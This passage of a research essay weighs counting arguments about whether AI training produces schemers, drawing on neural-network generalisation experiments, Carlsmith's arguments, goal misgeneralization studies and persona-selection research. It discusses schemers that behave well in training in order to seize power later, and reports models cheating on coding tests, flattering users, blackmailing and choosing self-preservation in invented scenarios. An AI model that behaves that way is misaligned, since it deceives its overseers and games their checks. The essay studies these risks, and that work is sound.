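which is about 50 times the historical rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so even a million more faultless products from the old process would leave the estimate at about 0.5%. To lower it further, we would need better evidence that the process is unchanged, or a reason to think that a changed one would produce the fault less often.

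## A test case in trained neural networks

People rarely build a machine enough times to test whether counting its possible designs predicts the results. Small neural networks are an exception, because researchers can train a million of them on the same task and compare the results with the count.

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a picture, into an output. It multiplies numbers by its *parameters* (mostly weights on the connections between its units), adds up the results, and repeats this through several layers. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), training starts with random parameters and adjusts them in many stages to fit a set of examples. At each stage, the training program measures the *loss*, which is how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. It then works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose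 slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and its most common version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small batch of examples at each step instead of the whole set.

### The overfitting parody

The training program checks a network's answers only on the training examples. A network *overfits* if it gets those right but does badly on new ones. Before deep learning became popular, people commonly assumed that any model with more parameters than examples would overfit. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* turns that assumption into a parody of the argument that training will probably produce schemers:

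1. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, meaning a rule that gives one output for every input.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything with inputs it hasn't seen.
3. So there are more overfitting networks, and training will probably produce one.

Belrose and Pope applied this to a network that Caballero and colleagues described in 2022, which learned to add two four-digit numbers. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function for this task is a table with 100 million entries, one sum for each problem. There are 19,999^100,000,000 such tables, a number with about 430 million digits.

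The network trained on 992 problems. Excluding the tables that get any of those wrong removes only about 4,300 of the 430 million digits in the number of possible tables. A table picked at random from the rest would get about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 problems right, or one in 20,000. Nearly all the tables that fit the training problems therefore get most other problems wrong, but networks trained on this task do generalise.

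The parody also implies that wider networks, which have more units in each layer, should overfit more because they can compute more functions. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones.

### Tables that a network can't hold

Each answer in a table takes about 14.3 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 179 megabytes. A network with a million 32-bit parameters takes only 4 megabytes. It has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, or about 10^9,600,000, and it can't compute more functions than it has settings. It can therefore compute fewer than one in 10^420,000,000 of the tables, so most of the designs the parody counts are ones this process could never produce.

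That explains only part of the failure, because the network could still compute a great many bad functions. Belrose and Pope made this point themselves, using experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues. Goldstein's group "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks were almost perfect on the training examples but got less than 53% of new ones right, on a task where guessing gets 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way got 98.5%. The parameters of the poisoned networks also usually differed little from those of the good ones. So overfitting networks exist, and ordinary training passes near them without stopping at one.

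### Functions, programs and parameters

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who defends a different counting argument about scheming, replied that we should count algorithms rather than the functions they compute. Suppose that some data points lie on a straight line. A huge number of programs draw that line, since we can take the shortest one and add comments or other text that has no effect. Counting functions treats all these programs as one, which makes it look as if there is only one way to fit the line and endless ways to memorise the points and do something else in between. Hubinger thinks a method of counting that predicts overfitting is bad for that reason.

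Another commenter illustrated this with a file of a million bytes, or 8 million bits, that has to contain a program. A lookup table of the training answers that fills half the file leaves 4 million bits that can take any value, so there are 2^4,000,000 files with the table. A general rule that takes 1,000 bytes leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so there are 2^7,992,000 files with the rule. Files with the rule outnumber those with the table by a factor of 2^3,992,000, even if every way of filling the spare half of the lookup-table file gives different answers to new problems.

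The result depends on how long the table is. Listing the 992 addition problems with their answers takes about 41 bits each, or 5,000 bytes in all. If a program that adds takes 100 bytes, the count favours it over the table by a factor of about 2^40,000. But a table of ten problems takes only about 50 bytes, so with ten training problems the count would favour memorising. The count therefore predicts that learners will generalise only once they have enough examples.

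Belrose doubted that any of this applies to neural networks. She replied that training adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that it is easy to count only programs of a fixed size. He was also happy to count parameter settings directly, though he thought nobody understood them well enough to do so effectively. Belrose pointed out that mathematicians already had tools for this. Hubinger agreed that these tools gave the sort of counting argument he liked, but added that it would be hard to draw conclusions about a trait like deception from such low-level properties.

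By this point they disagreed more about terminology than about networks. Belrose wouldn't call the correct version a counting argument, because it weights parameter settings by the distribution from which training draws its starting values instead of using the principle of indifference. That is a good reason to prefer this measure. But the argument still bases a prediction on a high base rate under a stated measure, and we can test how accurate the prediction is, as biologists did when they compared natural RNA with random sequences.

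### The same count inside a network

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of the file argument that applies to parameters. They imagined the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks a parameter setting uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. Nobody could run this rule on a large network, but it shows what to expect from a training method that doesn't favor any of these settings over the others.

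The argument is easiest to follow when each weight can take only q different values, a case that Madhow and Wang credit to Buzaglo and colleagues (2024). Suppose the network has D layers with W units each, and that a much narrower network with w units per layer could do the task. We can hide the narrow network inside the wide one by fixing the weights that lead into its w units. Each of these units has W inputs, so this fixes about w × W × D weights and leaves the others free. The share of all settings that do the task correctly is then at least

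1/q^(wWD).

Now consider a setting that gets more than a share ε of new examples wrong. The chance that it fits n random training examples is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). On average, then, the bad settings that fit the data make up a share of all settings below e^(−εn). The good ones outnumber them once

ε × n > w × W × D × ln q.

With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, we have to fix about 100,000 of the network's 10 million weights. If each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, good settings outnumber those with more than 5% errors after about 2.2 million examples. If we had to fix all 10 million weights, it would take about 220 million examples.

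Madhow and Wang extended the result to weights that vary continuously. This is harder because the settings in which a particular weight is exactly zero have no volume. They had to show that the small network tolerates slight changes in its weights, and the bound therefore also grows with that network's depth. They also showed that random settings can generalise when some training labels are wrong.

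This answers part of Belrose's objection, because the proof is about real network parameters, not programs. It is still far from explaining the addition network, which trained on 992 problems. Such bounds give a sufficient number of examples, and far fewer may be enough in practice. The proof also doesn't show whether gradient descent behaves like the dumbest possible rule.

### Guessing instead of training

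The *volume hypothesis* is that training tends to find parameter settings that generalise well because they take up much more of the parameter space than other settings that fit the training data. The main rival explanation is that gradient descent itself is biased towards solutions that generalise. Both explanations involve an *inductive bias*, a tendency to reach some solutions that fit the data rather than others, but they differ on its source. Experimenters can test between them by finding networks that fit the training data without using gradient descent.

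Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made an early large comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They used networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They collected a million networks, each trained on 10,000 images until it labelled all of them correctly. They then recorded how each network labelled 100 new images and treated those labels as its function. Each image can be labelled odd or even, so there are 2^100 possible functions. Only about one in 8 × 10^24 of these mislabels three or fewer images.

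For comparison, they needed random networks that also fit the 10,000 training images. Finding them by guessing would have taken far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, an approximation to random networks that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. Under both methods, the same few tens of functions had 90% of the probability. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random networks.

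Some of this agreement is expected because any two accurate methods will agree about most images. But there are 4,950 ways to get exactly two images wrong, so the methods could have been equally accurate and still made different mistakes. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other types of network, and with pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere. They concluded that most of the bias is present before training begins, and that the training algorithm has a smaller effect. A weakness of the comparison is that real networks are not infinitely wide.

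*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes the "Guess & Check" method of Chiang and colleagues (2022), which draws random parameters for a network until its training loss falls below a threshold. The networks found this way generalised about as well as trained ones, at least on very simple tasks.

Peleg and Hein (2024) tried the same method and got the opposite result. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Peleg and Hein found that guessed networks generalise worse than trained ones, and argued that the earlier finding was due to Chiang and colleagues' choices of starting values and loss scale. Peleg and Hein used only two classes of image and at most 32 training examples. There are about 4 billion ways to label 32 images with two labels, so guessing can take a great many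 attempts even at this size, and it would be impractical for hundreds of images in ten classes.

### Counting settings without guessing them

Pakman and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It changes a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination, but accepts a move to one 100 times as common only 1 time in 100. This pushes it towards rare settings that guessing would almost never reach.

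Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had used the algorithm on a toy problem in which points lie on a spiral. The settings that took up most of the zero-error volume had very high test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues applied it to real images in ten classes, from MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures, Fashion-MNIST. Their three networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The table shows the test accuracy of their basic network. For random settings, the figure is the most common accuracy among settings that fit every training image.

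| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing labels at random would give 10% accuracy, so random settings that fit the data generalise much better than the overfitting parody implies. But gradient descent does better in every row of the table. As the number of images increases, its lead falls from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. The other two networks mostly followed the same pattern, though for the deeper one, gradient descent's lead on MNIST rose from 8 points with 300 images to nearly 13 with 600.

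Pakman and colleagues think this trend reconciles the earlier results. Peleg and Hein had very few training examples, whereas Yang and colleagues (2026), who found support for the volume hypothesis, had many. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, the most common test performance among settings with low training loss was at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD. In one case, this stopped being true when the network was wide enough.

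The reconciliation is plausible, but whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks depends partly on how we measure it. A lead in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, even if one keeps making twice as many errors as the other. On MNIST, the basic random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment also stops at 600 images and uses weights with two possible values, so we can't infer from it how large the difference is for a modern network.

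### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Nobody can apply the Wang–Landau method to a large language model, but Scherlis and Belrose found a way to estimate the volume of the region of parameter space around a trained network where predictions stay nearly the same. They start from the network's parameters, move in a straight line in a random direction, and record how far they can go before its predictions change by more than a small amount. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the region's volume, and so the chance that random starting parameters would fall inside it.

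For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, so picking such a network out of random ones would take about 1.2 billion bits of selection. This doesn't count against the volume hypothesis, which requires only that bad solutions be much rarer than good ones, however rare both are.

Very small differences in a region's width can produce enormous differences in its volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a region twice as wide along every one of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. In a network with 3.4 million parameters, a region just 1% wider in every direction has about 10^14,700 times the volume.

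Scherlis and Belrose trained normal and poisoned versions of an image network of that size on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. By the end of training, the poisoned network took up less volume than the normal one, as the hypothesis predicts. It had taken up more for much of training, and fell below the normal network at around 30,000 steps, when its results on new images also became much worse.

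These estimates have a large and unknown error. The simplest version of the method usually gives a volume that is millions of orders of magnitude too small, because a few very long directions contribute nearly all the volume and random directions miss them. Scherlis and Belrose improved on it by sampling flatter directions more often, but they could not say how close the new estimates are to the true volumes. The method also compares only single regions. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* notes, regions don't have to be large individually if there are many of them, so many small bad regions could in principle have more total volume than the good ones.

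Belrose, who rejected counts of functions in 2024, therefore found some support for a count of parameter settings in 2025. She and Scherlis still thought the strongest form of the hypothesis is probably false for real networks. In that form, training samples settings exactly in proportion to their volume and how well they fit. But in a simple mathematical model, gradient descent moves much faster along steep directions than flat ones, so it doesn't spread evenly within a region. They preferred a weaker version, in which the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its volume, regardless of where in the region training stops.

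### Where the training method matters

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified kind of neural network that is a product of several tables of numbers. They proved that networks found by guessing generalise worse as they get wider, and that gradient descent does better than guessing in this setting. But they also proved that guessed networks generalise better as they get deeper.

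The experiments on images gave conflicting results about width and depth. Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped SGD but not guessing, and that extra depth did harm overall. Pakman and colleagues found that wider random networks nearly always generalised better, and that depth had mixed effects. They suspect that these differences come from the particular networks and datasets. If so, a forecaster can't yet tell from a network's shape alone how far off a prediction based on counting its settings will be.

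The choice of gradient descent method may also matter. Adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, usually reduce the loss faster than SGD but often generalise worse. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that these methods partly undo the uneven mapping from parameters to functions, so simple functions lose some of their advantage. They did not test this, and Mingard and colleagues found only slight differences between Adam and other methods on MNIST.

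### Simple functions and intended ones

Random networks are biased towards simple functions. According to Pakman and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and others, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) shows that the probability of a function in a random network can fall roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex. When Mingard's group changed the networks' settings to make their behaviour more chaotic, the bias weakened and the networks generalised worse. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because the researchers altered the bias and generalisation changed with it.

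But a simple function generalises well only if the task is simple in the same way. Pakman and colleagues make a related point about the volume hypothesis, that how well a function generalises depends on which new examples we test and what answers we want for them, not just on the training data.

Suppose none of the training problems in the addition task involved carrying a digit. Adding each column without carrying would fit all of them, and it is a simpler rule than ordinary addition. More programs or parameter settings might well compute this rule than ordinary addition, but a network that learned it would answer only about 9% of all four-digit problems correctly. We would need to know both the training problems and how many settings compute each rule to predict which rule the network learns.

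## The dispute over the goals of future AI systems

A network that learned to add without carrying could get every training problem right, if none of them required carrying, and still fail on most others. Similarly, an AI system that behaves well in every situation its developers test may have the goal they intended or a different one that leads to the same behaviour in those situations. People who expect a different goal often argue that far more unintended goals than intended ones would produce that behaviour.

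### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He divides a model's experience into episodes, where an episode is the stretch of time whose results affect how training adjusts the model. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each episode. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that could score highly:

- A *training saint* wants gold coins during the episode, as the developers intended.
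- A *misgeneralised* model wants something that closely matches this in training, such as round gold objects.
- A *reward seeker* wants the reward itself.
- A *schemer* wants something beyond the episode, and scores well now so that it or other AIs can gain power later.

The argument then has four steps:

1. The first three kinds of model need fairly specific goals to score highly.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode. It might want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.
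3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of the other kinds.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the *strict* counting argument. It is better than arguing that most possible goals are bad, because it counts only the models that score highly. But he doesn't endorse it, and he has doubts about more than one step.

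The second step assumes that scoring well now is a good way for a schemer to protect its goal, and Carlsmith isn't sure it is. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack better. He might end up caring about bricks instead of the charity. He also credits Katja Grace with pointing out that once a model is scheming, its exact goal no longer affects its score, so the goal could drift. The wide range of goals that makes schemers numerous therefore also makes scheming a less reliable way to protect any particular goal.

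His main doubt is about the last step. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. If we count restaurants, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 10 in 12, but if we think he chose a cuisine first and we don't know his taste, it is 1 in 3. Training might similarly favour one kind of model, and then the number of models of each kind would matter much less.

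Carlsmith also worries that the strict argument gives too little weight to selection. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps could make up the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million. But extra steps only help if something in training favours the non-schemer, because they can't separate two models that always score the same. Carlsmith thinks there may be a difference, because a schemer has to work out how to serve its hidden goal, but he allows that this extra effort may be too small to matter.

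He gives more weight to what he calls the *hazy* counting argument:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still score highly, if scheming is a good strategy for pursuing long-term goals.
2. So unless we have a good reason to think that training won't select a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously.

The number of goals still matters somewhat here. Carlsmith would give less weight to the idea that a model scores well so that its developers get a raise, because only one odd goal leads to that. But he calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and he suspects it may persuade him partly because people around him discuss scheming so much.

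Belrose and Pope replied that the two versions hardly differ, since both spread probability roughly evenly over what training might produce. They thought the strict version was at least precise. The vague version leaves room for very different estimates. If we give each of the four kinds of model equal probability, scheming gets 25%. If we give each goal equal probability, it gets nearly 100%. Trusting both methods equally gives about 62%. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 25%, for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained with 2023 methods on long and varied real-world tasks. He said the number came from his gut, so its match with the first figure is probably a coincidence.

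The hazy argument is a fair reason not to dismiss scheming. It isn't enough to determine whether its probability is 5% or 60%, because that depends on how training treats each kind of model.

### Whether goals are the right thing to count

Belrose and Pope also denied that goals are basic enough to count. On their view, we say that a system has a goal when many smaller parts of it together produce a certain pattern of behaviour, and training does not select one goal from a list and put it in the network. If they are right, giving every goal equal probability is like giving every cube volume equal probability when the factory worker sets the edge length. We should then count the parameters and the training data instead, because they explain the goal.

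A defender can accept this and count parameters. Evan Hubinger tried something similar when he compared three kinds of well-behaved model to figures from Christianity. Christ wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther looks up what God wants in the Bible. Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is a good bet, obeys because he expects punishment otherwise, and he could care about anything else. Hubinger argued that there is essentially one Christ, several Luthers (because there are several equivalent ways to point to the Bible), and a huge number of Pascals.

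One critic pointed out that there is more than one Christ if we count parameter settings. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, so a layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2,567 equivalent arrangements. This multiplies the number of Luthers and Pascals too, so it doesn't show that Hubinger had the order wrong. But nobody has measured what share of parameter settings belongs to each kind, and that could depend on much more than how many things a Pascal might care about.

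The same critic suggested a better count. Many of a capable network's internal predictions concern the distant future, while few match its reward almost perfectly. If training attached the network's motivation to one of these predictions at random, that prediction would probably be about the distant future. This method at least counts things that a network contains, but it still assumes that the choice is random and that the network's motivation can be separated from everything else it computes.

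Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the counting argument differently, by arguing that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are equivalent. Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely goals makes a training saint. Specifying that goal takes 10 bits, so saying that it is rare amounts to saying that it has a long description.

Carlsmith prefers to keep counting arguments and simplicity arguments apart. He calls this kind of simplicity trivial because it only restates how much probability we gave something to begin with. Suppose a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, and half of them are men. It takes one bit to establish that the murderer is a man, but that doesn't measure how complicated the murderer is. Similarly, schemers could be very numerous even if each one runs a more complicated algorithm than a training saint does. Byrnes's equivalence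 between counting and simplicity holds when the measure weights each model by its description length. The experiments with random parameters found that networks do lean towards simple functions, but they didn't measure goals.

Carlsmith also tried to estimate how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. A schemer that did without one would save a millionth of the model's capacity. In practice it would save much less, because it still needs the concepts of honesty and reward to fool its developers. It could save only on the parameters that specify which concept is its goal. Since 50 bits are enough to label 2^50 concepts, the saving is perhaps 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

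A saving of 50 bits is negligible if simplicity matters only because spare parameters help the model score better. But if training samples models by description length, the same saving makes each schemer 2^50 times as likely, or about 10^15 times. Carlsmith distinguishes these two roles for simplicity, and we can't tell how much the size of his estimate matters until we know which applies.

Carlsmith points out an odd consequence of the second role. If training strongly favours simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, we should expect schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever they were trained on. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, and presumably so are most people who worry about scheming, since the goals they describe usually have some connection to training.

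Byrnes's second claim doesn't depend on simplicity. He argued that once a system is capable enough to scheme, almost any goal is compatible with good behaviour in training. A system with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of making staples will both do what the developers ask while they wait. The selection ratio between the two goals is then 1, so further training can't correct a schemer's goal by rewarding its behaviour. This seems right, and it is a strong reason to worry about the goals a system has when it first becomes able to scheme, but it doesn't establish what those goals will be. Before that point, a goal that reaches beyond the episode reduces the model's reward whenever it leads the model to sacrifice present results for later ones, so training selects against it.

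### Many reasons to paint a barn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a broader version of the argument, covering more outcomes than scheming, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a page of the book's online resources, an AI could aim at something other than the target of its training because there are many ways to perform well in training. For example, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red might like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. On this view, it most likely has a mixture of such preferences, which could lead to almost any outcome if it became much smarter.

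The book's main evidence is an analogy with evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce, yet few try to donate sperm or eggs. Its authors also polled people online about paying $1 to have a million children born with one of their chromosomes. Because people have 46 chromosomes, this would spread as much of a person's DNA as about 21,700 ordinary children would. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused. The authors advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers and the hypothetical offer came from "a shady superbeing".

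The barn example shows that several motives, including the intended one, can produce the same behaviour, but not how likely each motive is. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* similarly notes that there are many possible proxies, which are goals that merely correlate with a high score in training, but that the goals the developers intended, and variants of them, are decent proxies too.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by three critics from the AI company Mechanize, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares rely more directly on counting. In it, they claim that most possible goals related to role-playing, even friendly role-playing, would have bad results if an AI pursued them hard. The critics reply that one could say the same about a colleague who brings biscuits to the office. Most possible goals connected with sharing biscuits may not be generous, but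 nobody concludes from this that the colleague is a poisoner.

The reply shows the weakness of the count but leaves out why we trust the colleague. We have a long record of people sharing food, and almost none of them were poisoners. We have no such record for AI systems powerful enough to get away with harm. As a substitute, Barnett and colleagues note that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that training never covered, and rarely catch one plotting against them.

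They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They think human learning is a closer parallel. If children grow up in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral, we can predict that they will think so too.

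This is a good objection to the analogy because it identifies a difference in the process that should affect the result. But fine control over the parameters helps only if the training data distinguish the developers' intended goal from the alternatives. Children hear people condemn moneylending in many different situations, but if an AI only ever paints barns, its trainers can't tell whether its goal is red paint or approving looks.

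### Turner's memo and Garfinkel's expectation

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, attacked a wider range of arguments in a memo on his website, turntrout. He wrote it in response to a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay and used their parody about overfitting. He included his own theorems in the criticism, calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He concluded that counting arguments provide practically no evidence that systems trained on text and then lightly adjusted using people's ratings will become schemers. A sound argument would have to estimate how much of the parameter space leads to scheming, and Turner doubted that anyone could do this because researchers can't yet reliably predict how an unfamiliar network will generalise.

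Turner also disputed the common assumption that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions, produces a system that wants a high score. He argued that the score only controls how strongly training adjusts the parameters after each action, and that whether the resulting system cares about the score is a separate question. He faulted Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for treating that question as settled.

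His conclusion does not cover systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and the memo lists people turning AIs into agents for large projects among the dangers he does worry about. This exclusion matters more now than when he wrote. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* reports that the scale of training after the text-prediction stage increased substantially during 2025, and the company expected this to continue. The memo could be right about lightly adjusted text predictors and still have little bearing on the systems that worry people most.

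Garfinkel's objection was more about how engineers work. He expected people to develop AI gradually, using feedback from each version to steer the next, much as they do with other technology. He granted that a system's goals might still diverge from what its developers wanted when conditions changed. That leaves open how much feedback it takes to correct a goal and whether the feedback has to come from the new conditions.

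### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied this in simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran to the end and often went straight past the coin. They found similar results in other games.

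| Game | During training | In the test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin placed at random | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese placed at random | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Target was a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem |
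| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In the keys game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests. Keys had been scarce in training, so collecting every key was useful there, but it wasted time in the test.

The same group then placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. A larger share of random levels helped further. We can estimate how small the incentive was from *CoinRun* (2023), in which a standard agent that had only seen coins on the right got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 random levels, because coins are often on the way. If 2% of training levels had random coins, such an agent would miss the coin in about 0.8% of all training levels, so a loss of that size was enough to change what the agent learned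 to pursue.

The feedback didn't have to cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent whose coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear within a small region of the upper right corner, the maze agent still used location as a guide, and kept doing so until the region was quite large. The number of varied examples that corrects one agent may therefore not be enough to correct another.

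These results support part of the book's argument. Several goals fit the training levels, and gradient descent, which controls every parameter, settled on the wrong one. But the results count against the idea that the choice among fitting goals is like a random draw. The agents behaved consistently when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. In the maze with the gem, the agent chose colour over shape in 89% of 102 trials. If each fitting goal had been equally likely, the results would probably have varied much more. The training method favoured features that were easy to learn.

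The experiment also gives some support to Belrose and Pope's doubts about goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the CoinRun agent that chose its moves had learned a different proxy from the part that estimated future reward, so it is hard to say which proxy was the agent's goal.

None of the agents understood that it was in training, so none of them could scheme. A schemer would deliberately go for the coin in the randomised levels, so its score would look the same as a training saint's.

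### Human text and high scores

Modern AI systems first learn to predict text, mostly written by people, and this supplies the candidate designs. Further training rewards some behaviour and so favours some candidates over others. How a system behaves in situations nobody checks depends on which candidates the text supplied and on which traits happen to go along with high scores.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, write in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a language model must learn to imitate many characters, or personas, to predict stories and arguments well. These include real people, fictional characters, and AIs from news and science fiction. They say further training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. Each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would respond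 that way.

Counting possible characters differs from counting possible goals. The goal of filling the universe with staples is easy to describe, but very little human writing is about people who want to do that. Still, counting characters doesn't by itself show that the outcome will be safe. A reader of nostalgebraist's *the void*, an essay on AI characters, argued that many possible characters would produce no bad output in training, including some that are only pretending. The reader also argued that the AI villains in the training text could affect which of those characters a model ends up with.

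Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris described the second part in December 2025, in Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They argue that we should expect a system to have motivations that lead it to behave in ways that make training preserve those motivations. Three kinds of system fit this description: what they call *fitness-seekers*, which seek whatever gets them selected, such as a high score; schemers; and systems with a jumble of habits that together happen to score well.

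An invented example shows how checking can change the result. Suppose an honest programmer's solutions pass a set of automatic tests 60% of the time, and a cheat, who writes code that works only on those tests, passes 90% of the time. The selection ratio of cheating is then 1.5. If reviewers also read the code and reject half of the cheat's successful solutions, the cheat passes only 45% of the time, and the ratio falls to 0.75. Over ten rounds, a ratio of 1.5 multiplies the odds of cheating by about 58, while a ratio of 0.75 divides them by about 18. The example is only an analogy, because training adjusts one network in small steps and doesn't choose among many programmers. But it shows why what the reward measures could matter more than how many kinds of cheat we can imagine.

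The difference between a fitness-seeker and a schemer matters even if both cheat equally often. One argument in the comments on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is that a fitness-seeker will probably behave in deployment much as it did in training, and that its goals are likely to be more limited. A schemer is close to the worst case, because it would behave well until it had a good chance of taking power.

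### What misbehaving systems seem to be after

If training picked goals more or less at random, we would expect misbehaving systems to pursue many different strange goals. If their misbehaviour instead comes from how training scores them and from the human text they learn from, it should look like cheating or like something a person or a fictional AI would do.

Mallen writes that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests into their code. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that largely wants to help but does sloppy safety work because it is also driven to score well. The paper calls this somewhat similar to the current situation.

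We would have been unlikely to predict this interest in scores by picking a final goal at random. The interest would make sense for a fitness-seeker, but also for a schemer that wanted to score well for other reasons, so cheating alone doesn't show which of the two a system resembles.

Other cases suggest that human text influences how a model behaves. In experiments on *emergent misalignment*, researchers trained language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models' replies in unrelated conversations then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by noting that a person who secretly puts security holes in somebody's program may well be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person.

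The best evidence for this explanation comes from a variation on the experiment. When the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, the models did not become malicious in general. The code they learned to write was essentially the same, but it no longer implied anything bad about its author. In another experiment, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. It is hard to see how the reward could favour that answer, but it fits the character of a nineteenth-century writer.

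Marks and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, what made it different from other AI assistants, and they wrote the start of its private reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its secret goal. The model went on to write that its secret goal was making paperclips. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a common example in writing about AI risk, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the later training encouraged this goal. If the model had chosen evenly among 10,000 everyday objects, it would have named paperclips one time in 10,000. The researchers had already supplied the idea that the model had a secret goal, so the result is evidence about where an invented goal comes from, but very little evidence that the model had a secret goal.

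Yudkowsky and Soares interpret the record differently. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of their online resources, claims that it fits a theory of "alien drives". According to Barnett and colleagues, the cases they list include:

- Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail and writing computer worms;
- several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented;
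- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks;
- the chatbot Grok praising Hitler;
- ChatGPT flattering its users after an update;
- chatbots encouraging delusions and suicide.

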